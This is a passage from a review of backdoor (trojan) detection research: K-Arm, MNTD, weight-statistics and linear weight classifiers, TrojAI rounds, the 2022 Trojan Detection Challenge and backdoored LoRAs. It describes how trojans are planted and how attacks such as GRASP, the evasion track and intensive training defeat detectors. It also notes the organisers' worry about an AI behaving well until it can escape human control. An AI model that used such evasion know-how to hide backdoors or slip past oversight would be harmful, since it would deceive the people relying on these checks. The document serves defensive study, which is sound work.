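where β is 100,000. Suppose one search has reduced its trigger from 3,000 to 1,000 in 20 seconds, and another has gone from 900 to 800 in the same time. The first scores 100 + 100 = 200 and the second 5 + 125 = 130, so K-Arm continues the first even though its trigger is still larger. In 30 percent of rounds it picks a search at random, which gives slow starters another chance. At the end, it reports a trojan if the smallest trigger falls below a fixed size, so it doesn't need the deviation test.

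Two additions made K-Arm practical. Before searching, it drops any class that rarely ranks near the top of the network's output on clean images, because training with a trigger tends to raise the target class's score slightly on all images. This cut the candidates in a 1,000-class network to 20. K-Arm also searches each pair of classes in both directions, because a planted trigger usually works in only one, while a small change can turn either of two similar-looking signs into the other. Adding this check raised the AUROC from 0.76–0.80 to 0.89–0.91 on TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds. An attacker could presumably defeat the check by planting a trigger in each direction.

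K-Arm needs gradients and fewer than 20 clean images per class. On the sealed test models, it scored an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the first four rounds. It took between 201 and 290 seconds per model, while Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit in all four rounds. Those rounds included filter triggers, which Shen and colleagues had said were outside the method's scope, and the overall score does not show how many of them K-Arm detected.

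They also tried to evade their own detector by training ten small classifiers to keep the target class's output low on clean images. Detection fell from 100 to 40 percent at one setting, but the classifiers' accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent, a drop that a buyer could notice.

### Filters, phrases and very exact triggers

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, say earlier methods fail on filters because they assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Their detector, FeatureRE, constrains the network's internal activations instead. Very different pictures can produce similar activations once they carry the trigger, even if the filter changed different pixels in each. Reese and colleagues describe a later method, UNICORN, that searches for an image transformation together with the mask and pattern, so it can cover patches and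 filters in one framework.

Text poses another difficulty because a detector can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, which a TrojAI team developed for text models, gets around this by inserting a blend of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusting their proportions. It then picks out the words that gained the most weight and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact phrase. On 3,839 models from three text rounds and two published attacks, its AUROC was about 0.9. A related method, DBS, gradually forces the blend towards a single word, because an attacker could not type a mixture of thousands of words.

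All gradient searches also rely on near misses. If a slightly wrong sticker sets off the trojan some of the time, gradients can guide the search toward the right one. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP that changes how the network responds to near misses, so that gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger, even though the trigger still works. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network is clean, especially if the attacker expected someone to look.

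### MNTD: learning which questions to ask

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a classifier to recognize trojaned networks without searching for the trigger. The defender first trains many small networks for the same task as the suspect network, leaving some clean and implanting randomly chosen trojans in the rest. The classifier then learns to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on a short list of inputs, called queries.

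Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the training networks, and let b be 1 for a trojaned network and 0 for a clean one. MNTD chooses the queries q₁ to q_k and the classifier g together:

minimise over g and q₁, …, q_k: sum over networks i of loss(g(fᵢ(q₁), …, fᵢ(q_k)), bᵢ)

The queries start as arbitrary images, and training adjusts them to best separate trojaned networks from clean ones. They need not contain a trigger or show anything recognizable. With ten queries and 43 classes, MNTD represents each network by 430 output values. Checking a new network then takes ten predictions and no gradients, so MNTD can work even if the buyer can only query the model.

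The heavy computation comes earlier, when the defender trains the example networks, which requires some clean data. MNTD does not require the trigger to be small, but it may miss a kind of trigger that its examples did not include. The suspect network's outputs must also have the same meanings as the examples' outputs. If class 7 is a stop sign in one network and a yield sign in another, their outputs are hard to compare.

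Universal litmus patterns, the artificial test images mentioned earlier, are closely related to MNTD and had this problem on TrojAI's models. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) reported in *Universal Litmus Patterns* that the method did well on networks they had trained themselves. Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 models from TrojAI's first round and obtained an AUROC of only 0.59 on the test models, though each scan took a tenth of a second. They suspected that the changing classes were partly responsible, and that the classifier had memorised triggers that did not recur. They could not run it on later rounds because the network architectures varied too much. The result suggests that MNTD may have the same weakness, but it does not test MNTD directly.

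### Looking only at the weights

Weight analysis uses no inputs. It assumes that learning a trigger changes the weights in a detectable way, for instance because the target class has to accept pictures of every kind of sign. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that adds up the final-layer weights leading to each class and checks whether one total is unusually high. More often, a program reduces each layer to summary statistics, such as its largest weight and its average, and trains a classifier on the statistics of models already known to be clean or trojaned.

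A classifier of this kind needs no gradients or clean images from the buyer, but it needs a labelled collection of similar models. It assumes more about the model than about the trigger, so a filter used as a trigger poses no special difficulty. Trojans are harder to detect in a large network with an easy task, because small changes spread across its many spare weights can hold the trojan. Quantization and pruning can also change the weights in ways that resemble a trojan. A suspicious score doesn't give the buyer a trigger to test.

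### How the two families compared in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with a reference set, while trigger inversion took more computing but held up better as models grew. They call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds. Their final report allows a rough check of this, because it gives AUROCs for one weight-statistics method and for the methods it classes as trigger inversion, with several rounds in common:

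| Round | Weight statistics | Methods classed as trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Only object detection shows a large gap, and its networks were the largest of the five rounds. The two results for game-playing agents are weak evidence about inversion, because the method used there measured how sensitive an agent was to each part of its view and gave the measurements to a trained classifier. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not explicitly invert a trigger. In an image round of September 2022, a linear classifier of the weights outscored the inversion method they list, 0.99 to 0.86.

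Some evidence suggests that weight analysis works less well on larger networks. One team kept the dataset and the kind of trigger the same, and found that detection became less accurate as the networks grew. But a larger network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, and TrojAI's later rounds supplied fewer. Part of the decline may therefore come from the shortage of examples rather than from better-hidden trojans. For language models, methods classed as inversion reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, though that result is based on far fewer models than the image rounds provided.

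The difference in running time is clearer. The weight-statistics method processed the whole first malware round in 613 seconds. The TrojAI team that built ODSCAN, an inversion method for object detectors, reported that Neural Cleanse and ABS would have needed about 50 hours for a single such model. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious classes and boxes, much as K-Arm does. Weight analysis can also be slow, and took more than 34 hours to process the whole object-detection round.

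One of the TrojAI teams proposed using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then inversion to examine the suspicious ones. For each model that inversion confirms, a buyer would get a candidate trigger to test on their own images. Any trojan that the weight analysis misses would never reach inversion, so the cut-off for suspicion would have to be low enough that many clean models also go through the slower check.

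## What did the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge find?

The Trojan Detection Challenge tested detectors on trojans whose makers had tried to hide them. The competition ran from July to November 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. On its website, the organisers asked how hard it is to detect "hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden".

Earlier evidence on whether trojans can be detected was mixed. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the competition, notes that recent detectors often exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 on existing attacks. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in simple cases, an attacker can build a trojan that is practically undetectable. The organisers also worried that a future AI system might behave well only until it had enough power to escape human control, and they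 considered trojans the closest existing analogue to this behaviour.

The funder Open Philanthropy provided $50,000 in prizes. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made submissions, 1,210 in all.

### Five tracks and 8,000 networks

| Track | Task | Networks | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection | Score each network for how likely it is to be trojaned | 3,000, half trojaned | AUROC |
| Target-label prediction | Name the class that the trigger produces | 2,000, all trojaned | Accuracy |
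| Trigger synthesis | Mark the trigger's position and shape | 2,000, all trojaned | Overlap with the true trigger |
| Evasive trojans | Make trojaned networks that detectors miss | Made by the teams | Highest AUROC among three detectors (lower is better) |
| Final round | Detect trojans made with a method from the evasion track | 1,000, half trojaned | AUROC |

The 8,000 networks the organisers trained for the detection and analysis tasks are small. They take up a little over 60 GB in total, or about 7.5 MB each, which corresponds to roughly 1.9 million 32-bit weights per network.

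All the networks in the challenge classify images. Those in the collections for detection, target-label prediction and trigger synthesis are split equally among four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The evasion track and the final round used only digit classifiers. The organisers left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect trojans for them.

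Half of the trojaned networks in the detection track respond to a patch, a rectangle of random black and white pixels whose size and position vary between networks. The other half respond to random noise blended into the whole image. Both kinds of trigger work on images of every class and always produce the same target class, so they are simpler than TrojAI's conditional triggers. The organisers made detection difficult by training the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones and to behave normally when shown patterns similar but not identical to the trigger.

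Published descriptions of these networks disagree about the CIFAR architecture and about whether all the networks started from random weights, both of which matter to anyone analysing their weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, give the CIFAR architecture as ResNet18 and write that all the networks started from random weights. Mazeika and colleagues, who trained the networks, describe the CIFAR ones as Wide ResNets. The files confirm that the CIFAR networks are Wide ResNets. On the competition's forum, tak (2022), in *Loading model.pt*, reported an error when opening a network, and Mazeika replied that the Wide ResNets for CIFAR needed an extra file of code. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), who ran their detector on the collection in *DeBackdoor*, give the exact version as Wide ResNet-40-2.

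The organisers say they made each trojaned network by further training a clean one. The clean networks probably started from random weights, since the organisers mention different initialisations when discussing a replacement set. Huster and colleagues are therefore right that the networks, unlike those in TrojAI's fine-tuned rounds, do not derive from a shared public model, so a detector has no common original whose weights it can subtract.

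### What the teams were allowed to do

Teams in the 2022 challenge downloaded the test networks without labels, ran their own software on them and uploaded a score for each, whereas TrojAI teams sent their detectors to NIST and never saw the test models. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, teams could make five submissions a day on the validation set but only five in total on the test set, so they had little opportunity to adjust a detector to the test scores.

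Teams could use as many clean images as they liked. The organisers wrote in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* that they did not consider limits on clean images very realistic. They forbade teams from training additional networks, because this would have favoured those with more computing power. They relied on the teams' honesty and checked the winners' code.

Teams could also label the test networks their detector was most confident about, add them to its training examples and retrain it. The organisers agreed to this when a member of the eventual winning team asked about it in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (pavel.pleskov, 2022). A buyer who has received a single network can't do this, so the scores may be somewhat higher than the same methods would achieve on networks that arrive one at a time.

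Two days after the validation phase began, the organisers changed the rules because a participant had found a loophole in the detection track's validation set. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, Mazeika (posting as mmazeika, 2022) banned the use of features unrelated to trojans, such as a counter that records how many batches of images a network has trained on. That counter alone could separate trojaned networks from clean ones if the trojaned networks had trained for longer.

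After the organisers replaced the validation set, MNTD, one of their baseline detectors, scored 0.09 lower. They suspected random variation in the triggers, but with 1,000 networks in each set, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.02, so something else may have changed as well.

### Near-perfect detection from simple statistics

The organisers ran three established detectors as baselines: Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for a trigger, and MNTD, which learns from example networks. The winning teams beat them by a wide margin in every track where both competed:

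| Track | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection (AUROC) | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Target-label prediction (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis (overlap) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round (AUROC) | 0.603 | 1.000 |

Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in all four. In the detection track, MNTD reached 0.634 and ABS 0.629. The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs with one of each. Neural Cleanse ranked about 66,000 of these pairs in the wrong order, and the winner about 50.

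Part of that gap may be due to how the organisers ran the baselines. In a late October forum post, *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), mmazeika explained that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse for a different software library and adapted ABS to the competition's architectures. They had not yet asked the original authors to check either version.

Popovic and colleagues argue that the baselines' assumptions don't hold for these networks. For example, Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being unusually small, which can fail on the digit classifiers. Some of the trigger patches measure 10 by 10 pixels in a 28 by 28 picture, large enough to redraw part of a digit. A search can therefore find an effective patch in a clean network too, often one that turns other digits into an 8. Popovic and colleagues call this trigger-like weakness, which nobody planted, a natural backdoor.

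A team of three from the trading company Exness won the detection track. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team analyzed the networks' weights by combining simple summary statistics of each layer into one list per network and training simple regression models on the lists.

If the statistics were each layer's mean, spread, smallest weight and largest weight, a five-layer digit classifier would become a list of 20 numbers. Judging by the size of the final-round files, such a classifier has roughly 200,000 weights, and the teams had only 250 labelled digit classifiers to learn from. A regression model with 200,000 inputs could easily fit differences that happened to separate only those 250 networks, which is much less likely with 20 inputs.

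Mazeika and colleagues report that the method did well on the digit and CIFAR networks, but they do not say the same of the traffic-sign networks, which are vision transformers, a different type of architecture. The Exness team also used trigger inversion, and most winning entries combined different methods for different kinds of network. In Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), Pavel Pleskov says the team developed three solutions to the main task. Its three members had one working day a week for the competition and ran all their experiments on a home-built computer on Pleskov's balcony, so beating the published detectors evidently did not require a large laboratory.

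The organisers were surprised that weight statistics worked, given how many weights a network has, and took this as a sign that trojans may be hard to implant without leaving a large mark on the weights. They called this "good news for defenders". But the regression models were trained on hundreds of labelled networks, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

### Knowing there is a trojan without knowing the trigger

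In the trigger-synthesis track, teams had to mark which pixels the trigger covers. The organisers compared each answer with the true mask:

overlap (intersection over union) = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

The winning team, HRI, submitted masks that overlapped the true triggers by 28.4 percent on average. For comparison, if the true trigger is a square of 6 by 6 pixels and a team marks a square of the same size two pixels too far right and two too low, the squares share 16 of the 56 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 28.6 percent. Mazeika and colleagues report that HRI's masks touched the true trigger most of the time, while MNTD's often did not, so HRI's average did not come from a few very good answers and many complete misses.

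A perfect score may be impossible, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others that work just as well, and teams get no credit for finding those. The organisers expected this to be less of a problem here, since they had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers.

The results in the other tracks suggest that detecting a trojan and finding its trigger are quite separate skills. The Exness team ordered trojaned and clean networks almost perfectly, but its predicted trigger locations had an overlap of only 11.1 percent with the real ones. Its regression on layer statistics scores the whole network and doesn't show which pixels the trigger covers. The teams that did best on triggers searched for them. PurdueRutgers, which combined K-Arm with a newer inversion method called PixelBackdoor, named the correct target class for 96.2 percent of the networks in one track but reached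 an overlap of only 28.1 percent in the other.

This matters for compression because a buyer who knows only that a network is trojaned can't check whether the trojan still works after 4-bit rounding. A recovered trigger that works on the original network helps, but it may depend on slightly different weights from the planted one, so the attacker's trigger may still work after compression even if the recovered one doesn't. Even a perfect answer in this track would not have been enough for such a test, because teams had to give only the trigger's position and shape, not its pixel colours.

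### The evasion track and its scoring flaw

In the evasion track, each team acted as the attacker and submitted 200 trojaned digit classifiers that met the 97 percent minimum for attack success. The organisers chose the triggers and target classes. The organisers restricted the track to digit classifiers so that it would not produce hard-to-detect trojans in advanced models.

The organisers then ran three detectors on the entries. The first was MNTD, which they trained on some of a team's own networks and tested on the rest. The second relied on accuracy. The third pasted random patterns onto images and checked whether the network predicted one class more often than the others, as it would if many different patterns could trigger the trojan. A team's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors.

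Ordinary trojans scored 0.941, and the organisers' own evasive trojans scored 0.739. The three winning entries scored 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, so the best of the three detectors seems to have done little better than guessing on them.

The organisers admit that the scoring was flawed. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a detector separates the two groups well but ranks them the wrong way round. Suppose the three detectors scored 0.49, 0.30 and 0.20 on an entry. Its official score would be 0.49, which would suggest that its trojans were undetectable, but reversing the third detector's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.80. The rules therefore rewarded teams for pushing the accuracy-based and pattern-based detectors below 0.5, even though the hardest trojans to detect would have left them at exactly 0.5. A fairer score would have used the higher of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC for each detector.

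Mazeika and colleagues write that all the winning entries still beat the baseline trojans after correcting for this flaw, but the published scores are uncorrected. The flaw doesn't affect the result for MNTD, which did no better than chance on the winning entries. That result is also more striking, because MNTD had trained on networks from the same entry. Its failure here therefore can't be due to a difference between the networks it trained on and the ones it had to classify, which is how Popovic and colleagues explain MNTD's weakness.

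### The final round

For the final round, the organisers used the evasion method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to make 500 trojaned digit classifiers, which they mixed with 500 clean ones. They had originally planned to use the first-placed entry. *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022) explains that they supplied no new training examples because they wanted to see how existing detectors coped with an unfamiliar way of implanting trojans.

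The baselines did badly, with Neural Cleanse scoring 0.603, MNTD 0.498 and ABS 0.490, each lower than its score on the organisers' own evasive trojans. Two teams, Di Tang and IUB, scored a perfect 1.000, and Exness scored 0.997. IUB's detector was again a classifier that worked directly on the weights, this time a deep network of a type normally used for time series.

The organisers concluded that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find. The final round supports this well, because two teams succeeded easily on the same 1,000 networks where three established methods failed. A low score from known detectors is therefore weak evidence that a trojan is undetectable in principle.

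But the evasion teams had optimised their networks against three particular detectors, none of which classified layer statistics, and they had no chance to respond to the detectors that beat them. The final round also kept the digit images and drew its triggers from the same distribution as before, so only the method of implanting the trojan was new. An attacker who knew that the buyer would examine layer statistics might do better, but the competition did not test that.

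### What researchers can download

The networks are on Zenodo, a public research archive. *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (32.3 GB) holds the training and validation networks for all the tracks of the primary round. Each track also has its own download that includes the test networks, such as the 23.7 GB *Trojan Detection Challenge - Detection Track Dataset* (2022). *Trojan Detection Challenge - Final Round Dataset* (2022) holds the 1,000 final-round networks and is 851 MB. Zenodo restricts access to the first release, which contained the loophole.

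Fewer of the networks have public labels. The training sets came with labels, and the validation labels appeared on the competition's website in February 2023. Huster and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only the training labels were available, so they seem to have missed the validation labels. The labels for the test sets and the final round are harder to find. In rmb8's (2022) forum thread, *Full dataset release after competition close*, Mazeika promised to release the true labels after the competition. In November 2023, another user wrote there that the official data still did not seem to include them.

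That leaves 2,000 detection-track networks with public labels, half of them trojaned. The target-label and trigger-synthesis tracks add 4,000 more networks, all known to be trojaned. These include the test-set networks, for which only the target class or the trigger mask is missing.

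## Do high scores show that detectors recognise trojans in general?

The winning detectors in the 2022 challenge separated trojaned networks from clean ones almost perfectly, partly by using simple statistics of the weights. But they had learned from hundreds of labelled networks that the same organisers had made in the same way. A buyer's suspicious network comes from somewhere else, so the detectors may not work on it if they learned only how one group's trojaned networks differ from its clean ones. Huster and colleagues' results help to test this because they applied one very simple detector to many collections.

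### A linear classifier on the weights

Their detector treats the weights of a network as a long list of numbers, x, and calculates

probability of a trojan = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c · x + b)))

where the coefficients c and the constant b come from training on labelled networks. Each weight raises or lowers the score in proportion to its size. The detector never runs the network on an image, and it can't express a rule such as "a large weight here matters only if that one is small".

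A network stores its weights in blocks called tensors. A small layer may have 64 weights, while the vocabulary table of a language model has 20 million and would dominate any selection of weights. Huster and colleagues therefore fit a separate classifier to each tensor and keep the 25 tensors that work best on networks held back from training. From those tensors, they keep the 1,000 individual weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5.

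Some weights will pass this selection by chance. Among 200,000 weights unrelated to trojans, the highest-scoring would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 on 250 networks. Only scores on networks not used in the selection are therefore informative.

If all the networks come from one public model, the detector subtracts that model's weights and divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone makes no difference to a linear classifier, since it shifts every network by the same amount. Together, the two steps keep the pattern of the changes but remove their size, so changes of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.001 look the same as changes of 0.004, −0.002 and 0.002.

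Networks that start from random weights pose a different problem, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, moves the weights to other positions without changing the network's behaviour. The weight in position 17 of one network may do the job of the weight in position 52 of another, so comparing them position by position yields mostly noise. Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting each tensor by size. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.5). After sorting, the first position always holds the smallest weight and the middle one the median, so the detector can compare the distribution of the weights but has no information about what each one connects.

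Sorting made a large difference on the 2022 challenge networks:

| Dataset | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The perfect score on CIFAR-100 without sorting is surprising for networks that started from different random weights. One possible reason is that many weights in the same tensor shifted in the same direction, so their order would hardly matter. The trojan could have caused such a shift, or it could have come from another difference in how the organisers trained the two groups.

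On TrojAI's image classifiers from September 2022, which Huster and colleagues describe as fine-tuned from public models, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. Networks with a common origin tend to keep their hidden units in the same order, and sorting removes that information.

The method generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture, although 20 were enough in one experiment with small clothing classifiers.

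### The failure in round 13

Huster and colleagues also submitted the detector to NIST's sealed tests. They used the same method in every round, whereas most competing teams adapted theirs. The table gives the AUROC of their standard version, without sorting, and of the best detector from any other team:

| TrojAI round | Task | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
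| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and in other ways. All seven versions of the linear classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The standard version had a cross-entropy of 1.14, much worse than the 0.693 it would have had if it had assigned every network a probability of 0.5, so it was often confident and wrong.

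The most likely cause of the failure in round 13 is the change between training and test networks, though it's unclear from that round how much of the failure came from the new triggers alone. The task itself doesn't explain the failure, because round 10 also used object detectors. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because rounds 13 and 15 both supplied about 40 training networks per architecture, and the classifier scored 0.97 in round 15.

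The detector that reached 0.93 used a form of trigger inversion, which relies less on resemblance to earlier examples. Reese and colleagues found that the accuracy of the best team's detectors in this round hardly depended on the trigger's details. The performance of two weaker teams, one of which used weight statistics, varied with the background images, the size of the trigger and how often it appeared in a picture.

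### Two explanations for a high score

A detector may score highly because trojans themselves change a network's weights in a recognisable way. A network that lets a few pixels override the rest of the picture may need unusual weights, whatever the pixels are. Alternatively, the detector may have learned to recognise how a particular laboratory makes trojaned networks. The 2022 organisers, for example, made theirs by training clean networks further, which may have left traces in the weights. A detector that recognised those traces would score well on that collection but fail on a trojaned network made another way.

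Some early work supports the first explanation. The detector in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), which looks for a class with unusual final-layer weights, found every trojan on datasets common in this research. It uses no labelled examples, so it can't have learned a laboratory's habits from them. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) found strong links between early and late layers in trojaned networks that were rare in clean ones, as if the trigger had a shortcut to the output. That analysis used images with the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have.

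The clothing classifiers provide a more direct test. Huster and colleagues trained 400 of them on the Fashion-MNIST dataset, some clean and the rest with a trigger. The trigger was either a checkerboard, which makes a small total change to the picture, or a watermark, which changes each pixel only slightly. They trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, the AUROC was 0.83 or 0.97 on checkerboard networks, depending on the architecture, and 1.0 or 0.99 on watermark networks. Without sorting, it was between 0.45 and 0.63.

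The sorted classifier had therefore learned something that two quite different triggers share. But the same people trained all 400 networks on the same pictures, so this shared feature could still come from the training procedure. The final round of the 2022 challenge is slight evidence against that, because weight-based detectors did almost perfectly on trojans implanted by a method absent from their training examples.

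*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) found a sign of trojans in language models that was weaker when fewer training examples carried the trigger. The study examined LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. Its trojaned adapters produce words such as "HACKED" when the trigger appears. In one model, the researchers took the main direction of an adapter's weight change and looked for those words among the 20 that it favoured most. The first such word had an average rank of 4.75 when 5 percent of the training examples carried the trigger, 9.59 at 3 percent and 20.35 at 1 percent, where a rank of 21 means that no such word was in the list.

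Their detector nevertheless classified every test adapter correctly, including those with weak trojans. It uses 20 statistics of each adapter, such as how concentrated the change is in a single direction, so it must detect something besides the visible word. The test adapters had the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as the training adapters, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a different attack. Each test included only 50 clean adapters, so the detector's real false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6 percent even though it raised no false alarms.

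The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, and the most informative statistic differed between them. When they compared adapters across families, the trojaned ones did not group together. Trojans shifted the statistics consistently within each family, but the choice of family had a larger effect. If that holds elsewhere, both explanations are partly right, because trojans do leave a mark but its form depends on the kind of network.

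### Changing how the trojans were made

The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers kept the triggers the same but varied how intensively they trained small language models on the examples containing those triggers. The trojans still worked. The researchers then ran PICCOLO and DBS, the two inversion methods for text, and a classifier of layer statistics adapted from a winning entry in the 2022 challenge.

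Training more or less intensively than usual made the trojans harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, more intensive training reduced the share of trojaned models that the layer-statistics classifier caught from 100 percent to zero. The classifier had learned from 100 models trained with TrojAI's usual settings, and the more intensive training had moved the weights far outside the range of those examples. This share was measured at a fixed cut-off, so the classifier might still have rated some trojaned models as more suspicious than clean ones, but that wouldn't help a buyer with only one model to check.

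Inversion methods could find the correct trigger but still reject it when training was less intensive, because the trigger changed the model's answer less decisively. More intensive training made the model respond only to the exact trigger, so almost-correct triggers gave the search no guidance. Evaluators usually choose settings that plant an effective trojan quickly, but an attacker who trains a model only once has less reason to save time and more reason to avoid detection.

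A change of architecture can hurt detection just as much. *ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested MNTD and universal litmus patterns, which both classify a network by its responses to learned images. The two methods had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on traffic-sign networks with a simple architecture that was in their training examples. On MobileNetV2, an architecture they had not been trained on, their AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.54, about the same as guessing.

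ArcGen adds a step that adjusts the responses until a second classifier can no longer identify which architecture produced them. This improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5 percent, so trojans in different architectures seem to share something that the older methods missed. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) also reports a learned detector that stayed reliable on MobileNetV2 after training on a different architecture. It needed only about 20 example networks, and its results stayed stable when the trigger's size and frequency in training changed. Failure on a new architecture is therefore a weakness of particular detectors rather than inevitable.

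Detectors that don't learn from examples can still be fitted to a collection through their cut-offs. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) compared several methods that use a fixed cut-off, including Neural Cleanse, and found that the published values were not the best for other combinations of architecture and dataset. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose a new cut-off for each combination using more than 1,000 labelled networks. The scores therefore measure each method after tuning that a buyer without labelled networks can't repeat.

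### TrojAI's tests of its own detectors

The program's evaluators examined the same question using the detectors teams had submitted. Reese and colleagues distinguish overfitting, where a detector memorises its training networks, from over-specialisation, where it works only on the kind of network in its own round.

Detectors from the second, third and fourth image rounds were tested for over-specialisation by running each on the networks of the other two rounds. Most of those that did well on their own round did clearly worse on the others. One team's detectors did well on the third round, for which it had built them, but poorly on the second and fourth. The team behind K-Arm improved over time. Its second-round detectors did poorly on the fourth round, but some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second and reasonably well on the third.

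These results are weaker evidence of general skill than they may seem, because by the fourth round the team had already seen networks from earlier rounds. The evaluators measured performance by cross-entropy, so some detectors may have ranked the unfamiliar networks better than the results suggest.

To check for overfitting, the evaluators compared scores on the training, test and holdout networks of the fourth round. The K-Arm team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the training networks and poorly on the other two sets. Its next submission scored worse on the training networks but better on the others, and it passed the round. Teams did not score noticeably higher on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had probably not exploited the feedback from repeated submissions.

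Performance also depended on the detectors' own settings. The evaluators varied six training settings, one at a time, in a weight-statistics detector that had an AUROC of 0.987 on the object-detection round of August 2022. They tried 128 values of each setting, retraining the detector for each value and running it on 119 networks, which gave 15,232 classifications per setting. When they varied how many features the detector's decision trees could use, 3,135 classifications (21 percent) were wrong. The error rate was 10 percent when they varied the learning rate and 1 percent when they varied the minimum number of examples at the end of a branch.

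The learning rates that led to wrong verdicts largely overlapped with those that led to correct ones, so no range was clearly safe. A developer can find good settings by trial and error on labelled networks, but someone checking an unfamiliar kind of network has to reuse those settings without knowing whether they still suit it.

Across many rounds, detection accuracy correlated more strongly with how evaluators had trained the networks than with which well-known architecture they used. In the August 2022 round, detectors were right about 92 percent of networks trained on batches of up to 4 images, and 81 percent of those trained on larger batches. Architecture may have mattered less than in ArcGen's tests because the teams had training examples of each architecture. These correlations also come from small samples. One image round had about 300 networks to represent some 900 million possible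 combinations of settings.

Another analysis, using software that searches data for likely causes, linked detection in two rounds to the settings for adversarial training. The evaluators had added this training to help the networks learn and had not meant it to affect the trojans. The effect appeared small in the image round they examined most closely, but it shows how an incidental choice by a collection's makers can influence the scores.

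### Does spare capacity hide trojans?

Some researchers suspect that a trojan can be hidden in the spare weights of a network that is larger than its task requires. In a network with no spare weights, adding a trojan would mean changing weights that are already in use, which should leave clearer traces.

Huster and colleagues found some support for this in a round of language tasks. With only about 23 training networks for each combination of task and architecture, many of their classifiers did poorly. After they added the published test networks to the training set, the average AUROC on the holdout networks was 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better for the simpler architectures, DistilBERT and Electra, than for the more complex RoBERTa.

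Their results on the 2022 challenge also fit the conjecture. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks share an architecture, but classifying photographs into 100 classes is harder than classifying them into 10 and should leave less capacity unused. Without sorting, the detector scored 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. In TrojAI's image round of September 2022, detectors correctly classified 87 percent of networks with more than 15 classes and 76 percent of those with fewer. However, having more classes also makes it easier for an inversion method to identify an unusual one, so capacity may not be the reason.

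A round with only 80 game-playing agents gave mixed results. Reese and colleagues report that detectors correctly classified 95 percent of the shallower networks and 84 percent of the deeper ones, as the conjecture would predict. But the detectors correctly classified only 85 percent of the narrow networks, compared with 94 percent of the wider ones, which have more capacity.

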